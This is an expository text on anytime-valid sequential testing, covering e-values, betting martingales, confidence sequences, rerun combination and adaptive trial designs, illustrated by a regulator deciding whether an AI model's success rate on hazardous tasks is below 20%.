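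Ramdas and Wang find a similar turning point for normally distributed data with a known spread. If the null hypothesis is that the mean is zero and the gambler bets on a mean of μ, wealth grows only when the true mean is more than half of μ. In their example, the gambler bets on a mean of 5 and the single observation is 2. The p-value is 2.3%, which counts against the null hypothesis, but the e-value is 0.08, because an observation of 2 fits a mean of zero much better than a mean of 5. An e-value measures the evidence for one particular rival explanation, so a small e-value may only mean that the gambler bet on the wrong one.

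### Betting without knowing the true rate

One way to choose a bet is to plan for the worst case. Suppose the developer claims that the success rate is at most 10%. Grünwald and colleagues prove that, for a family of problems that includes this one, the bet with the highest guaranteed growth is the likelihood ratio between the two boundary values, here 10% against 20%. If the claim is true, the growth rate is at least 0.037, because lower success rates increase it.

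The worst-case approach fails if the developer claims only that the rate is below 20%. The true rate might then be 19.9% or even closer to 20%, where growth is almost impossible, so the bet with the best worst case is to stake nothing. *Optimal e-values for testing the mean of a bounded random variable* (2026) demonstrates this failure for success-or-failure data and shows that a relative criterion fixes it. The gambler compares each bet with the one they would have made had they known the true rate, and picks the bet whose largest shortfall is smallest. When the null hypothesis is a single distribution and one number is unknown, Grünwald and colleagues put the shortfall in log wealth at about half the logarithm of the number of attempts, plus a constant. After 1,000 attempts, half the logarithm is 3.5, while a gambler who knew the rate was 10% would expect a log wealth of 37.

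Ramdas and Wang describe two practical methods. The method of mixtures divides the starting money among several gamblers who bet on different rates, and adds up what they hold. If *w*(*q*) is the share given to the gambler who bets on *q*, total wealth after *n* observations is

*M*(*n*) = Σ *w*(*q*) × [*q*(*X*₁) × … × *q*(*X*ₙ)] / [*p*(*X*₁) × … × *p*(*X*ₙ)],

where the sum runs over the chosen alternatives and the shares add up to 1. (For a continuous range of alternatives, an integral replaces the sum.) The gamblers may not add money later. The total is a valid test martingale because a weighted average of fair games is itself fair. In the running example every gambler must bet on a rate below 20%, since one who bet on 30% would make money from a dangerous model.

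A stake of 1 can be split equally among three gamblers who bet on 5%, 10% and 15%. Their total is always at least a third of what the best of them would hold after starting with the whole stake, so it reaches 20 no later than that gambler would have reached 60. For a model at 10%, this limits the average to about 115 attempts, compared with 82 to 85 for the right bet alone. A model at 15%, which the bet on 10% might never clear, is now certain to be cleared eventually, after at most about 500 attempts on average. On the record from the previous section, with successes at attempts 12 and 25, the mixture reaches 20 at attempt 39, one attempt earlier than the single bet, because the gambler who bet on 5% did well enough to make up for the other two.

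The plug-in method uses one gambler who learns. Before each observation the gambler picks an alternative from the data so far, and wealth becomes

*M*(*n*) = [*q*₀(*X*₁)/*p*(*X*₁)] × [*q*₁(*X*₂)/*p*(*X*₂)] × … × [*q*ₙ₋₁(*X*ₙ)/*p*(*X*ₙ)],

where *q*ᵢ₋₁ depends only on the first *i* − 1 observations. In the running example, the gambler might estimate the success rate as (successes so far + 1)/(attempts so far + 10), bet on that estimate, and sit out any attempt for which it is 20% or more. The first bet is then on 10%. By attempt 12, after 11 failures, the estimate has fallen to 4.8%, and the success at that attempt costs the gambler about three quarters of their money. Wealth on this record reaches 20 at attempt 41.

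Learning preserves the guarantee because the gambler still places each bet before the attempt it concerns, so wealth remains a test supermartingale. Under fairly weak conditions, wealth under both methods eventually grows as fast as it would for a gambler who knew the true distribution. For mixtures, Ramdas and Wang add that the gambler must spread the starting money over the whole range of alternatives.

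### Null hypotheses that contain many distributions

The running example is simple because a bet against exactly 20% also works against every higher rate. Suppose instead that a developer alternates between easy and hard tasks, and the regulator treats the model as dangerous if the average of its two success rates is at least 20%. The null hypothesis now includes 20% on both kinds of task, 40% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones, and infinitely many other combinations. A bet against one combination may make money when another is true.

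Universal inference handles such cases by comparing the gambler's predictions with the best explanation that the null hypothesis can offer after the fact. In the form that Ramdas gives in his slides, the numerator is the same as in the plug-in method (or a mixture), and the denominator is the highest probability that any distribution in the null hypothesis assigns to the data:

*M*(*n*) = [*q*₀(*X*₁) × … × *q*ₙ₋₁(*X*ₙ)] / max over *p* in the null of [*p*(*X*₁) × … × *p*(*X*ₙ)].

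If the null hypothesis is true, one of its distributions generated the data, and the maximum is at least the probability of the data under that distribution. *M*(*n*) therefore never exceeds the likelihood ratio against that distribution. This ratio is a test martingale, so *M* is an e-process.

For example, suppose the model succeeds in 8 of 50 easy attempts and none of 50 hard ones. The combination of success rates in the null hypothesis that best fits this record is 40% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones. If the gambler applies the plug-in estimate above to each kind of task separately, without the 20% cap, *M* is about 38 and the regulator can clear the model. The cap is unnecessary because the denominator already allows for every combination in the null hypothesis.

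Universal inference works very widely. Ramdas and Wang know of no other test for some simple-sounding null hypotheses, such as that the data come from a mixture of normal distributions. It loses some evidence, however, because it always gives the null hypothesis its best fit. Grünwald and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of data and under mild conditions, a growth-rate optimal e-value exists even when the null hypothesis contains many distributions. In their examples, it is a likelihood ratio against a particular weighted average of those distributions. Ramdas says that a single e-value from universal inference always does worse than this optimum. But the optimal e-values for successive sample sizes do not always form an e-process, and determining when they do is an open problem. A developer who wants to stop between planned batches may therefore need universal inference despite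 its lower growth.

### Scores between 0 and 1

Graders may award partial credit for completing some steps of a hazardous task, so that each attempt receives a score between 0 and 1. A likelihood ratio would require a model of how these scores are distributed, which nobody is likely to have. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid the need for one by betting on the mean directly. If the null hypothesis is that the mean score is at least 0.2, a score of *X* multiplies wealth by

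1 + λ × (0.2 − *X*), with λ between 0 and 1.25.

λ can't exceed 1.25 because a perfect score would then leave the gambler with nothing, and any larger λ could leave them in debt. The expected multiplier is 1 + λ × (0.2 − mean), which is at most 1 under the null hypothesis whatever the shape of the distribution. If scores can only be 0 or 1, λ = 0.625 gives multipliers of 1.125 and 0.5, the same as in the running example. Ramdas and Wang show that for null hypotheses defined by a mean like this, every e-value that can't be improved upon has this form, so the gambler loses nothing by using only bets of this form.

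The size of λ should depend on how much the scores vary. A model that scores exactly 0.1 every time has the same mean as one that scores 1 in 10% of attempts and 0 in the rest, but the gambler can safely use λ = 1.25 against it and multiply their wealth by 1.125 each attempt. Their wealth passes 20 after 26 attempts, while against the all-or-nothing model this takes about 82 attempts on average. The gambler doesn't know the spread in advance, but can estimate it from past scores, as in the plug-in method. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that betting methods of this kind adapted to the unknown variance and greatly outperformed older bounds in simulations.

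### What counts as a fresh observation?

These bets on success or on scores work only if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the expected result of the next attempt is at least 20%, given everything seen so far. The way the tester picks the tasks affects both whether this condition holds and which claim the bets test.

| How the tester picks tasks | Null hypothesis the bet can test |
|---|---|
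| A new task at random from a large population, with one attempt at each | The average success rate over the population is at least 20% |
| A task at random from a fixed list before every attempt | The average success rate over that list is at least 20% |
| The same task every time | The success rate on that task is at least 20% |
| Tasks from a fixed list in any order | The success rate on every task in the list is at least 20% |

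The population can contain tasks of very different difficulty. Before each draw, the chance of success is the population average, whatever happened in earlier draws.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks can mislead a regulator who cares about the model's success rate across the whole population of tasks. If the model always succeeds at a fifth of the tasks and always fails at the rest, its average rate is exactly 20%. Suppose a developer draws ten tasks at random, attempts them in rotation and treats every attempt as a fresh observation. There is an 11% chance that the model can do none of the ten, in which case wealth passes 20 at attempt 26. There is a 27% chance that it can do just one, in which case each round of ten attempts multiplies wealth by 1.44 and wealth eventually reaches 20. The developer can therefore clear a dangerous model 38% of the time, even though every bet follows the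 formula and the chance of clearing one is supposed to be at most 5%.

The remedy is to treat each task as one observation. The tester averages the repeated attempts at a task into one score between 0 and 1 and makes one bet per task. Ten tasks could then never lead to clearance, because each multiplies wealth by at most 1.25, and 1.25 to the tenth power is only 9.3. Extra attempts still help if the model's results vary from one attempt to the next, since they make the scores less noisy and allow larger bets. Similarly, if the tester draws templates at random and uses all the near-identical tasks built from each, every template counts as one observation.

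With a fixed list, the order of the tasks matters. Suppose a list starts with 80 tasks that the model can't do and ends with 20 that it always does. Its average success rate is 20%, but the first 26 attempts all fail and wealth passes 20. This refutes only the claim in the table's last row, that the model succeeds at least 20% of the time on every task, which can be false even if the model's average success rate is dangerous.

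Drawing the tasks in random order solves the problem, and the tester need not return tasks to the list after using them. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas extend their method to this kind of sampling, where the results so far change the odds for the remaining tasks. For example, suppose a list has 200 tasks with one recorded attempt at each, and the null hypothesis is that at least 40 of those attempts succeed. If the first 50 tasks drawn include 3 successes, the other 150 must include at least 37, or 24.7%, for the null hypothesis to be true. A failure is then less likely under the null hypothesis than at the start, so at fair odds a winning bet on failure pays a profit of 33% instead of 25%.

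Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, let the tester use predictions from earlier models' records to choose which questions on a fixed list to ask more often. To correct for this, the tester must give more weight to the results of questions that were unlikely to be chosen. Wrong predictions slow the growth of evidence but don't affect the error guarantee. In the betting version, very uneven choices also slow it, because a rarely asked question has so much weight that the gambler must keep every stake small to avoid debt. On some of their synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random did better than more elaborate rules.

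## How can an estimate of capability be read at any time?

The bets described so far test only the claim that the model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts. A regulator will usually also want an estimate of the success rate, since models at 2% and 18% would both pass but may call for different precautions. An ordinary confidence interval gives such an estimate, but its guarantee holds only if the number of attempts is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives a new interval after every attempt, and the probability that all of these intervals contain the true rate is at least the stated confidence level.

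### One promise for all the intervals

Let *C*(*t*) be the interval after *t* attempts and θ the true success rate. The two guarantees look similar:

Ordinary 95% interval: for each *t*, P(θ is in *C*(*t*)) ≥ 95%.

95% confidence sequence: P(θ is in *C*(*t*) for every *t*) ≥ 95%.

Suppose a hundred developers each run an assessment. With ordinary 95% intervals, about five developers will have an interval that misses the true rate at attempt 50, and about five will at attempt 500. These will not all be the same developers, so the number who have had a wrong interval at some point keeps growing. With a 95% confidence sequence, we would expect at most five developers ever to have a wrong interval. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, simulated this contrast with 90% intervals.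 The cumulative error rate of the ordinary intervals started at 10% and climbed quickly as data accumulated, while the confidence sequence's error rate never went above 10%.

A confidence sequence is therefore valid at any stopping time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows that it is also valid at a time chosen in hindsight. A developer could search a complete record for the most favorable interval, and the chance that it excludes the true rate would still be at most 5%.

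For the same reason, we can keep only the values that lie in every interval so far. Ramdas points out that this running intersection is itself a confidence sequence. It never gets wider, and there is at most a 5% chance that it ever becomes empty. An empty intersection suggests that the model or the test conditions changed. Ordinary intervals can't be used for this check, because their running intersection will eventually become empty even if nothing has changed.

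### From bets to intervals

A confidence sequence can be built from imaginary gamblers, one for each possible success rate. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against their own rate. The interval contains every rate whose gambler has never reached 20. It can miss the true rate only if the gambler betting against that rate reaches 20, and by Ville's inequality the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. This bound holds for any number of gamblers, because only one of them bets against the true rate. The interval narrows as the others reach 20.

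For example, suppose each gambler bets that the true rate is half the rate assigned to them. The gambler assigned to 20% then bets on 10%, as in the running example. On the earlier record, with successes at attempts 12 and 25, the gamblers for all rates above 19.6% have reached 20 by attempt 40, so the upper limit is 19.6%. The model passes at the same attempt as before. Two more successes would raise the limit to 24.7%, but the upper end of the running intersection would stay at 19.6%.

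These gamblers give only an upper limit, and it stops improving. For a model at 10% it settles near 13.8%, however long testing continues, because the gamblers assigned to rates between 10% and 13.8% are betting on rates too far below the truth. Howard and colleagues trace this defect to the use of a single alternative, and the method of mixtures removes it. Suppose every gambler spreads their money evenly over all rates from 0% to 100%. Bets in both directions are fair here because each gambler is betting against one exact rate. With money spread this way, the gamblers' predictions make every number of successes from 0 to *n* equally likely, with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The wealth of the gambler assigned to rate *p* is therefore

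*M*(*n*) = [1/(*n* + 1)] / P(exactly the observed number of successes, if the rate is *p*).

The 95% confidence sequence contains every *p* for which this is below 20, which means every *p* that gives the observed number of successes a probability above 0.05/(*n* + 1). For 10 successes in 100 attempts, the interval runs from 2.9% to 22.8%.

### How much wider is it?

A formula is available when the data are normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. Each gambler bets against a possible mean *m* and spreads their money over alternatives in a bell curve centred on *m*, with standard deviation *r* × σ. If *S* is the sum of (*X* − *m*)/σ over the first *t* observations, wealth is

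*M*(*t*) = exp[*r*²*S*² / (2(*t r*² + 1))] / √(*t r*² + 1).

Requiring this to be below 1/alpha and solving for *m* gives the normal-mixture interval:

sample mean ± σ × √{ [2(*t r*² + 1) / (*t*² *r*²)] × log(√(*t r*² + 1) / alpha) }.

The analyst must choose the tuning constant *r* before seeing the data. A large *r* works best for detecting large differences from *m*, which show up early, and a small *r* works best for small differences, which take longer to detect. Waudby-Smith and colleagues derive the value that makes the interval narrowest at a target sample size. For a 95% interval, *r*² should be about 8.2 divided by the target size. The table compares this interval's width with that of an ordinary 95% interval, the sample mean ± 1.96σ/√*t*.

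| Tuning | Width at 100 observations | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r*² = 0.082 (target 100) | 1.55 times | 1.66 times | 1.82 times |
| *r*² = 0.01 (target about 820) | 1.87 times | 1.55 times | 1.67 times |
| *r*² = 0.00082 (target 10,000) | 4.56 times | 1.95 times | 1.55 times |

No choice of *r* brings the ratio below about 1.55. For a model with a 10% success rate, σ is 0.3, so after 1,000 attempts the ordinary interval extends 1.9 percentage points either way and the confidence sequence with *r*² = 0.01 extends 2.9. Planning for too many attempts widens the interval more than planning for too few. A developer who plans for 10,000 attempts and stops after 100 has an interval more than four times the ordinary width, while one who plans for 100 and continues to 10,000 has an interval only a little wider than necessary.

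Some of the extra width is unavoidable. According to the law of the iterated logarithm, the sample mean will stray from the true mean by almost σ × √(2 log log *t* / *t*) again and again as sampling continues. That is about 1.97 standard errors at 1,000 observations and 2.46 at a billion. This multiple grows very slowly but without limit, so any interval that extends a fixed number of standard errors either side of the sample mean will eventually miss the true mean.

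The normal-mixture interval shrinks slightly more slowly than this law requires. Howard and colleagues give a formula that achieves the best possible rate:

sample mean ± 1.7σ × √{ [log log(2*t*) + 0.72 log(10.4/alpha)] / *t* }.

But this interval is about twice the ordinary width at 100 observations and 2.1 times at 1,000. The normal mixture with *r*² = 0.01 is narrower until about 80 million observations. Both intervals allow the same 5% probability of error, and one that assigns less of it to early observations to be narrower later must be wider early on. Howard and colleagues recommend their formula only where a simple expression is vital. They also construct a mixture that stays within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

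If testing has a firm limit, we can make the intervals narrower by giving up validity beyond that limit. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs large-sample intervals that hold at every moment between a first look, after *m* observations, and a last look, at a chosen multiple of *m*. These are continuous versions of the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming designs. By the end of the window, the O'Brien–Fleming version is at most about 15% wider than an ordinary interval. In simulations with windows starting at 1,000 observations and ending at 1,500 to 3,000, the new intervals were narrower than the confidence sequences, and their overall error rate matched the intended one. An assessment with a fixed budget could use them, but they would not protect a regulator from a developer who reaches the end of the window without clearance and keeps testing.

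### What the intervals assume

The interval for counts of successes and failures is exact at every sample size if each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what came before. Drawing tasks at random from a large population meets this condition.

For scores between 0 and 1, the same construction works with the bets on the mean from the previous section. The gambler assigned to a mean of *m* multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ(*X* − *m*) at each score *X*, and λ can now be positive or negative, within the limits that keep the gambler out of debt. Ramdas suggests setting λ close to

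(average score so far − *m*) / [variance so far + (average score so far − *m*)²],

which approximately maximises the growth of wealth. The intervals require known limits on the scores and a mean that stays the same given the past. On skewed scores, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that they adapted to the asymmetry as well as to the variance. Some classical intervals for bounded scores, named after Hoeffding and Bernstein, turn out to be special cases with particular betting rules, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes.

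For measurements with no known upper limit, such as the time a model takes to complete a task, an analyst can use an asymptotic confidence sequence, which is approximately valid in large samples. Waudby-Smith and colleagues show that the normal-mixture formula provides one if we replace σ with the standard deviation of the data so far. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution, and extreme values must be slightly rarer than a finite variance alone would guarantee.

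*Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) uses similar asymptotic intervals to monitor software releases at Netflix. These intervals have the same centre and standard error as ordinary regression intervals, but they multiply the standard error by a factor that depends on sample size. Adjusting for each device's performance before the upgrade halved the average number of observations needed.

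An asymptotic interval can fail badly if it is applied too early. If a model fails its first attempt, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A regulator who relied on the interval after one attempt would clear a model with a true success rate of 20% in 80% of cases. Analysts therefore ignore the interval until they have a reasonable starting sample. Mathis and Waudby-Smith found that about 100 observations were enough for their own large-sample intervals in simulations with skewed data.

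No starting sample is large enough for every distribution. Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas (2023), in *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference*, warn that the approximation can take arbitrarily long to become accurate. They prove that it becomes accurate at a common rate across a group of distributions if extreme values are limited throughout the group and the variance never gets close to zero. Rare successes bring the variance close to zero. If the danger line were 0.1% instead of 20%, a model exactly on the line would have a 37% chance of failing all of its first 1,000 attempts, in which case the interval would again collapse to zero. The exact methods do not have this problem.

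If the success rate changes during testing, some confidence sequences still cover its running average, including an asymptotic one from Waudby-Smith and colleagues and several exact ones from Howard and colleagues. But the average can hide a recent change. A model that succeeds 5% of the time for 100 attempts and 30% for the next 100, perhaps because the testers found better prompts, has a running average of 17.5%. An interval that covers this average might lie wholly below 20% while the model's current rate of 30% is dangerous.

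### Cleared, flagged or still open

With a confidence sequence, a regulator can give three answers instead of two:

- clear the model if the whole interval is below 20%;
- flag it as dangerous if the whole interval is above 20%;
- report that the question is open if the interval includes 20%.

A model can be wrongly cleared or wrongly flagged only if an interval misses its true rate, so the chance of ever making either error is at most 5%. The table shows results for three models, using the exact interval for successes and failures.

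| Observed rate | Successes | 95% interval | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 of 100 | 2.9% to 22.8% | Open |
| 10% | 20 of 200 | 4.3% to 18.8% | Clear |
| 30% | 30 of 100 | 16.9% to 45.7% | Open |
| 30% | 60 of 200 | 20.1% to 41.3% | Flag |
| 20% | 20 of 100 | 9.3% to 34.8% | Open |
| 20% | 200 of 1,000 | 15.7% to 24.8% | Open |

An "open" status can describe two different situations. After 10 successes in 100 attempts, the data favour safety and more testing will probably settle the question. After 200 in 1,000, the regulator knows that the rate is close to the threshold, which may be reason enough for precautions. A model whose status is open remains uncleared because the burden of proof is on the developer, but a regulator who reported only that neither model was cleared would hide the difference between them.

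The interval gives more information than a single bet, but it can take more attempts to clear a safe model. After 10 successes in 100 attempts, the interval still includes 20%, but a gambler who had bet only on a 10% rate against 20% would have wealth of 39, enough for clearance. The gamblers behind the interval also bet on rates above 20%, which helps to flag dangerous models but wastes money when the model is safe. A regulator can use the targeted bet for clearance and the interval for flagging and estimation, each with its own 5% error limit. The risk of a wrong decision about any model is still at most 5%, because a dangerous model can only be wrongly cleared and a safe one can only be wrongly flagged.

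### Stopping for futility

Stopping for futility means ending an assessment because it is unlikely to clear the model. This can't increase the risk of clearing a dangerous model, because a confidence sequence is valid under every stopping rule and a model isn't cleared if its assessment is abandoned. The developer therefore doesn't need to announce a futility rule in advance or follow one consistently. They may give up on a safe model, but the chance of this is at most 5% if they give up only when the whole interval is above 20%.

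Developers can often stop much sooner by looking at the lower limit, which is the most favourable rate the interval still allows. After 20 successes in 100 attempts, the lower limit is 9.3%. If the model succeeded at that rate from then on, the interval would fall below 20% after about 220 more attempts, so continuing could be worthwhile. After 200 successes in 1,000 attempts, the lower limit is 15.7%, and even at that rate the interval would take about 1,800 more attempts to fall below 20%. A developer who can run only another 500 has good reason to stop and work on the model's safeguards instead.

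Stopping for futility is also reversible. If the budget later grows, the developer can resume testing the same model and add the new attempts to the old record, and the 95% guarantee will cover the whole sequence.

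## How is evidence combined when an assessment is continued or rerun?

Resuming an unfinished assessment extends the existing record, but a rerun is often a separate exercise, with new tasks, a different team or a different bet. The developer usually orders it after seeing the first result. Suppose the model succeeds in 3 of 40 attempts, and the bet on a 10% rate yields an e-value of 9.8, about half of what the regulator requires for clearance. The developer then orders a rerun of 30 attempts on freshly drawn tasks, with the betting restarted from 1. The model succeeds twice, which yields an e-value of 6.8. Neither result is enough alone, but if the developer discloses both, the regulator can multiply them. The product is about 66, so the model passes.

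### Carrying the winnings forward

Multiplying the e-values amounts to staking all the winnings from the first assessment on the second. This is legitimate if the second bet is fair or unfavourable given everything that came before it:

𝔼[*E*₂ | everything known before the rerun] ≤ 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

The first e-value, *E*₁, is already known when the rerun starts, so we can treat it as a constant when averaging over what might happen in the rerun. Therefore

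𝔼[*E*₁ × *E*₂] = 𝔼[*E*₁ × 𝔼[*E*₂ | everything known before the rerun]] ≤ 𝔼[*E*₁] ≤ 1,

and the product is an e-value. The developer's reasons for ordering the rerun don't matter. If they decide against one, we set *E*₂ to 1, because a gambler who skips a game keeps their money, and the condition still holds.

The argument extends to any number of reruns. The running product is a test supermartingale that takes one step per assessment, so by Ville's inequality, if the model is dangerous, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, provided that the developer discloses every rerun. A bad result can lower the product. If the model had succeeded in 6 of the 30 new attempts, the rerun's e-value would have been 0.26 and the product would have fallen to 2.6.

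If the bet stays the same throughout, the product is the gambler's wealth after 5 successes in 70 attempts. But the second team may bet differently, as long as it chooses its bet before the rerun starts. Since the model succeeded in 7.5% of the first 40 attempts, the team could bet on a rate of 7.5% instead of 10%. The rerun would then yield 8.2, and the product would be 80.

The regulator should check that both assessments test the same claim. If the rerun uses a different set of tasks, each bet is fair or unfavourable when the model succeeds at least 20% of the time on that bet's own tasks. The null hypothesis for the product is therefore that the model succeeds at least 20% of the time on both sets. A product above 20 is evidence that the success rate is below 20% on at least one set, but that may not be the set the regulator is worried about.

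### Reruns on the same tasks

If the regulator cares about a large population of tasks, repeated attempts at the same tasks cause problems between assessments as well as within one. Suppose the 40 tasks in the first assessment were drawn at random, and the model always does the same thing on the same task. A rerun on those tasks will produce another e-value of 9.8 and a product of 95, but no new information. A developer who ordered four such reruns would clear a model whose true success rate is exactly 20% at least 16% of the time, because any first result of 5 or fewer successes takes the product past 20 by the fourth rerun.

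The second bet was fair before the first assessment, when nobody knew which tasks the tester would draw. It stopped being fair once the first assessment had shown that the model fails at most of them. The condition for multiplying therefore doesn't hold, but the regulator can still average the two e-values. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the quantities are related, so

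𝔼[(*E*₁ + *E*₂)/2] = (𝔼[*E*₁] + 𝔼[*E*₂])/2 ≤ 1.

In gambling terms, the developer splits the original dollar between two games. If a rerun on the same tasks yielded 6.8 after a first result of 9.8, the average would be 8.3, which is lower than the first e-value. To clear the model, the two e-values would have to add up to 40. The regulator can't do better without knowing more about how the assessments are related. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) cites a proof by Ruodu Wang that, among the rules that work for merging arbitrary e-values, only weighted averages can't be improved on.

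The developer must split the dollar before seeing the first result. Suppose a bet pays 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the developer submits a 2 as it stands but reruns after a 0 and submits the average. Half the time they submit 2, and the other half they submit 0.5 on average, so the expected payout is 1.25, more than the dollar staked. To avoid this, the developer can set aside half the dollar for a possible rerun and count it as lost if no rerun takes place. The first assessment would then need an e-value of at least 40 to clear the model on its own.

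Averaging the e-values is unnecessary if the regulator cares only about the tasks on a fixed list and the tester draws one at random from it before every attempt. Each draw is then a fresh observation, so the tester can multiply the e-value from a rerun on the same list by the earlier one.

### Reports that give only a p-value

An outside laboratory may report a p-value instead of an e-value. A calibrator is a formula, chosen in advance, that turns any valid p-value into an e-value. One of the simplest is the square-root calibrator:

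*E* = 1 / (2√*p*).

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is at worst spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of 1/(2√*p*) over that range is 1, so 1/(2√*p*) is an e-value.

| p-value | Reciprocal of the p-value | E-value from the square-root calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 100 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 15.8 |
| 0.0625% | 1,600 | 20.0 |

Converting a p-value into an e-value weakens the evidence considerably. Under the square-root calibrator, a p-value of 1%, comfortably significant at the 5% level, becomes an e-value of only 5, and a p-value has to fall to 1 in 1,600 before its e-value reaches 20, the threshold for that level. Taking the reciprocal of a p-value would give a larger number, but it amounts to picking the best of many tickets in hindsight, whereas a calibrator spreads the dollar over those tickets in advance. The square-root calibrator puts half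 the dollar on a ticket that always returns its price and the rest on tickets that pay only for smaller p-values. Other divisions suit particular p-values better, but the gain is modest. No calibrator in the family κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1, which includes the square-root calibrator, turns a p-value of 1% into an e-value of more than 8.

In the running example, 3 successes in 40 attempts give a p-value of 2.8%, and 2 in 30 give 4.4%. The calibrator converts these to e-values of 3.0 and 2.4, whose product is 7.1, compared with 66 from the bets themselves. Calibration is still useful when only one of the results is a p-value. If the first laboratory reported 2.8% and the rerun used the bet on 10%, the product would be just over 20, enough for clearance. This is valid only if the first laboratory fixed the number of attempts at 40 beforehand, because no calibrator can correct a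 p-value obtained by peeking.

### The older route through clinical trials

Trial statisticians reached much of this freedom by another path. For more than 30 years they have used adaptive designs, which let investigators change a trial partway through, for example by enlarging it or dropping a treatment. In a two-stage design, the investigators decide beforehand how each possible first-stage result will determine *A*, the error probability available to the second stage. This rule is the conditional error function, and it must satisfy

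0 ≤ *A* ≤ 1, and 𝔼[*A*] ≤ alpha if the null hypothesis is true.

After the first stage, the investigators may choose any second-stage test whose chance of a false rejection, given the first-stage data, is at most *A*. The overall chance of a false rejection is the average of these conditional chances, so it is at most 𝔼[*A*], which is at most alpha. The trial can stop and reject the null hypothesis at once if *A* is 1, and can no longer reject it if *A* is 0.

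A simple example is Fisher's product test, which uses a separate p-value for each stage and, at the 5% level, rejects the null hypothesis if their product is at most 0.0087. A first p-value below 0.0087 is enough to reject by itself. In the running example the first p-value is 2.8%, so *A* is 0.0087 divided by 0.028, or about 31%. The rerun's p-value of 4.4% is well below that, so the model passes. The first stage has to follow its plan of 40 attempts, but the developer can choose the size of the second after seeing the first result.

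Brannath and Fischer prove that conditional error functions and sequential e-values, the kind that can be multiplied, are formally equivalent. Starting from an adaptive design, let

*E*₁ = *A*/alpha and *E*₂ = *D*/*A*,

where *D* is 1 if the second stage rejects the null hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. (If *A* is 0, the trial is over and we can set *E*₂ to 1.) The first has an expected value of at most 1 because 𝔼[*A*] is at most alpha, and the second because the chance of a false rejection is at most *A*. Their product is 1/alpha if the trial rejects and 0 otherwise, so both methods reach the same decision on every possible record. In the other direction, if *M* is the gambler's wealth, the conditional error function is alpha × *M*, or 1 if that is smaller. The proof extends to any number of stages.

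The equivalence means that wealth also determines the error probability allowed in the next test. For the developer with an e-value of 9.8, this is 5% × 9.8, or 49%. They could replace the second bet with an ordinary fixed-sample test of 30 new attempts that the model passes if it succeeds at most five times. A model with a success rate of exactly 20% would pass that test 43% of the time. The overall chance of passing a dangerous model is still at most about 5%, because by Markov's inequality such a model reaches 9.8 at most about 10% of the time, and 49% of 10% is about 5%.

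The choice of second test affects whether later assessments can add evidence. If the developer uses the fixed test and the model succeeds six times, the product is zero and stays zero whatever later assessments find. With the bet on 10%, the same six successes would leave a product of 2.6, which later assessments could still increase. Brannath and Fischer see this as the main difference in emphasis between the two traditions, since adaptive designs are meant to use the whole 5%, while e-values leave something for continuation.

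An unfinished test can also supply the allowance. Suppose a developer has committed to the ordinary test of 50 attempts, which the model passes if it succeeds five times or fewer. After 40 attempts it has succeeded 3 times, so it will pass if it succeeds at most twice in the last 10. A model with a success rate of exactly 20% has a 68% chance of doing that. If the developer has to abandon the plan, perhaps because the remaining tasks have appeared online, they can use 68% as the level of a new test. With 30 fresh attempts, the model could pass with up to six successes.

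Hans-Helge Müller and Helmut Schäfer developed this principle for clinical trials in the early 2000s. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, generalize it to any test that reports a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, and use the same idea to build anytime-valid tests backwards from fixed-sample ones. They show that using this number as the significance level of the next test is the same as multiplying e-values, apart from a rescaling by alpha. They suspect that statisticians overlooked the idea because most tests in practice give only a yes or no. After a "no", the next test has a level of zero, and after a "yes", no further test is needed.

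### Changing the bar after seeing the data

The regulator may want to change the required strength of evidence after seeing the results. Suppose the assessment shows that the model can also help with a more harmful task than anyone expected. The regulator might decide that a false clearance would be worse than previously thought, and require an e-value of 100 (a 1% level) instead of 20. The product of 66 would then be too low, and the developer would need a further assessment with an e-value of at least about 1.5.

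Peter Grünwald's *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (2024) provides a theory for such decisions. In Brannath and Fischer's summary, he replaces the type I error rate with an expected loss and lets the loss depend on the data in any way. E-values, unlike p-values, keep their guarantee under these conditions. Brannath and Fischer give the example of two drugs for the same disease, one of which turns out to cause more side effects. It would be natural to demand stronger evidence that this drug works, but nobody could have chosen the right threshold before seeing the side effects.

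The guarantee takes a different form from the usual one. Let *a* be the level the regulator settles on after seeing the data, and let *R* be 1 if the regulator clears the model and 0 otherwise. If the regulator clears the model only when the e-value is at least 1/*a*, then *R*/*a* can never exceed the e-value, and so

𝔼[*R*/*a*] ≤ 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

If the level *a* is fixed in advance, this is the ordinary guarantee that the chance of a false clearance is at most *a*. If the level is chosen afterwards, the guarantee limits a weighted total in which a false clearance at 1% counts ten times as much as one at 10%. It doesn't limit the unweighted frequency of false clearances to any of the levels the regulator announces.

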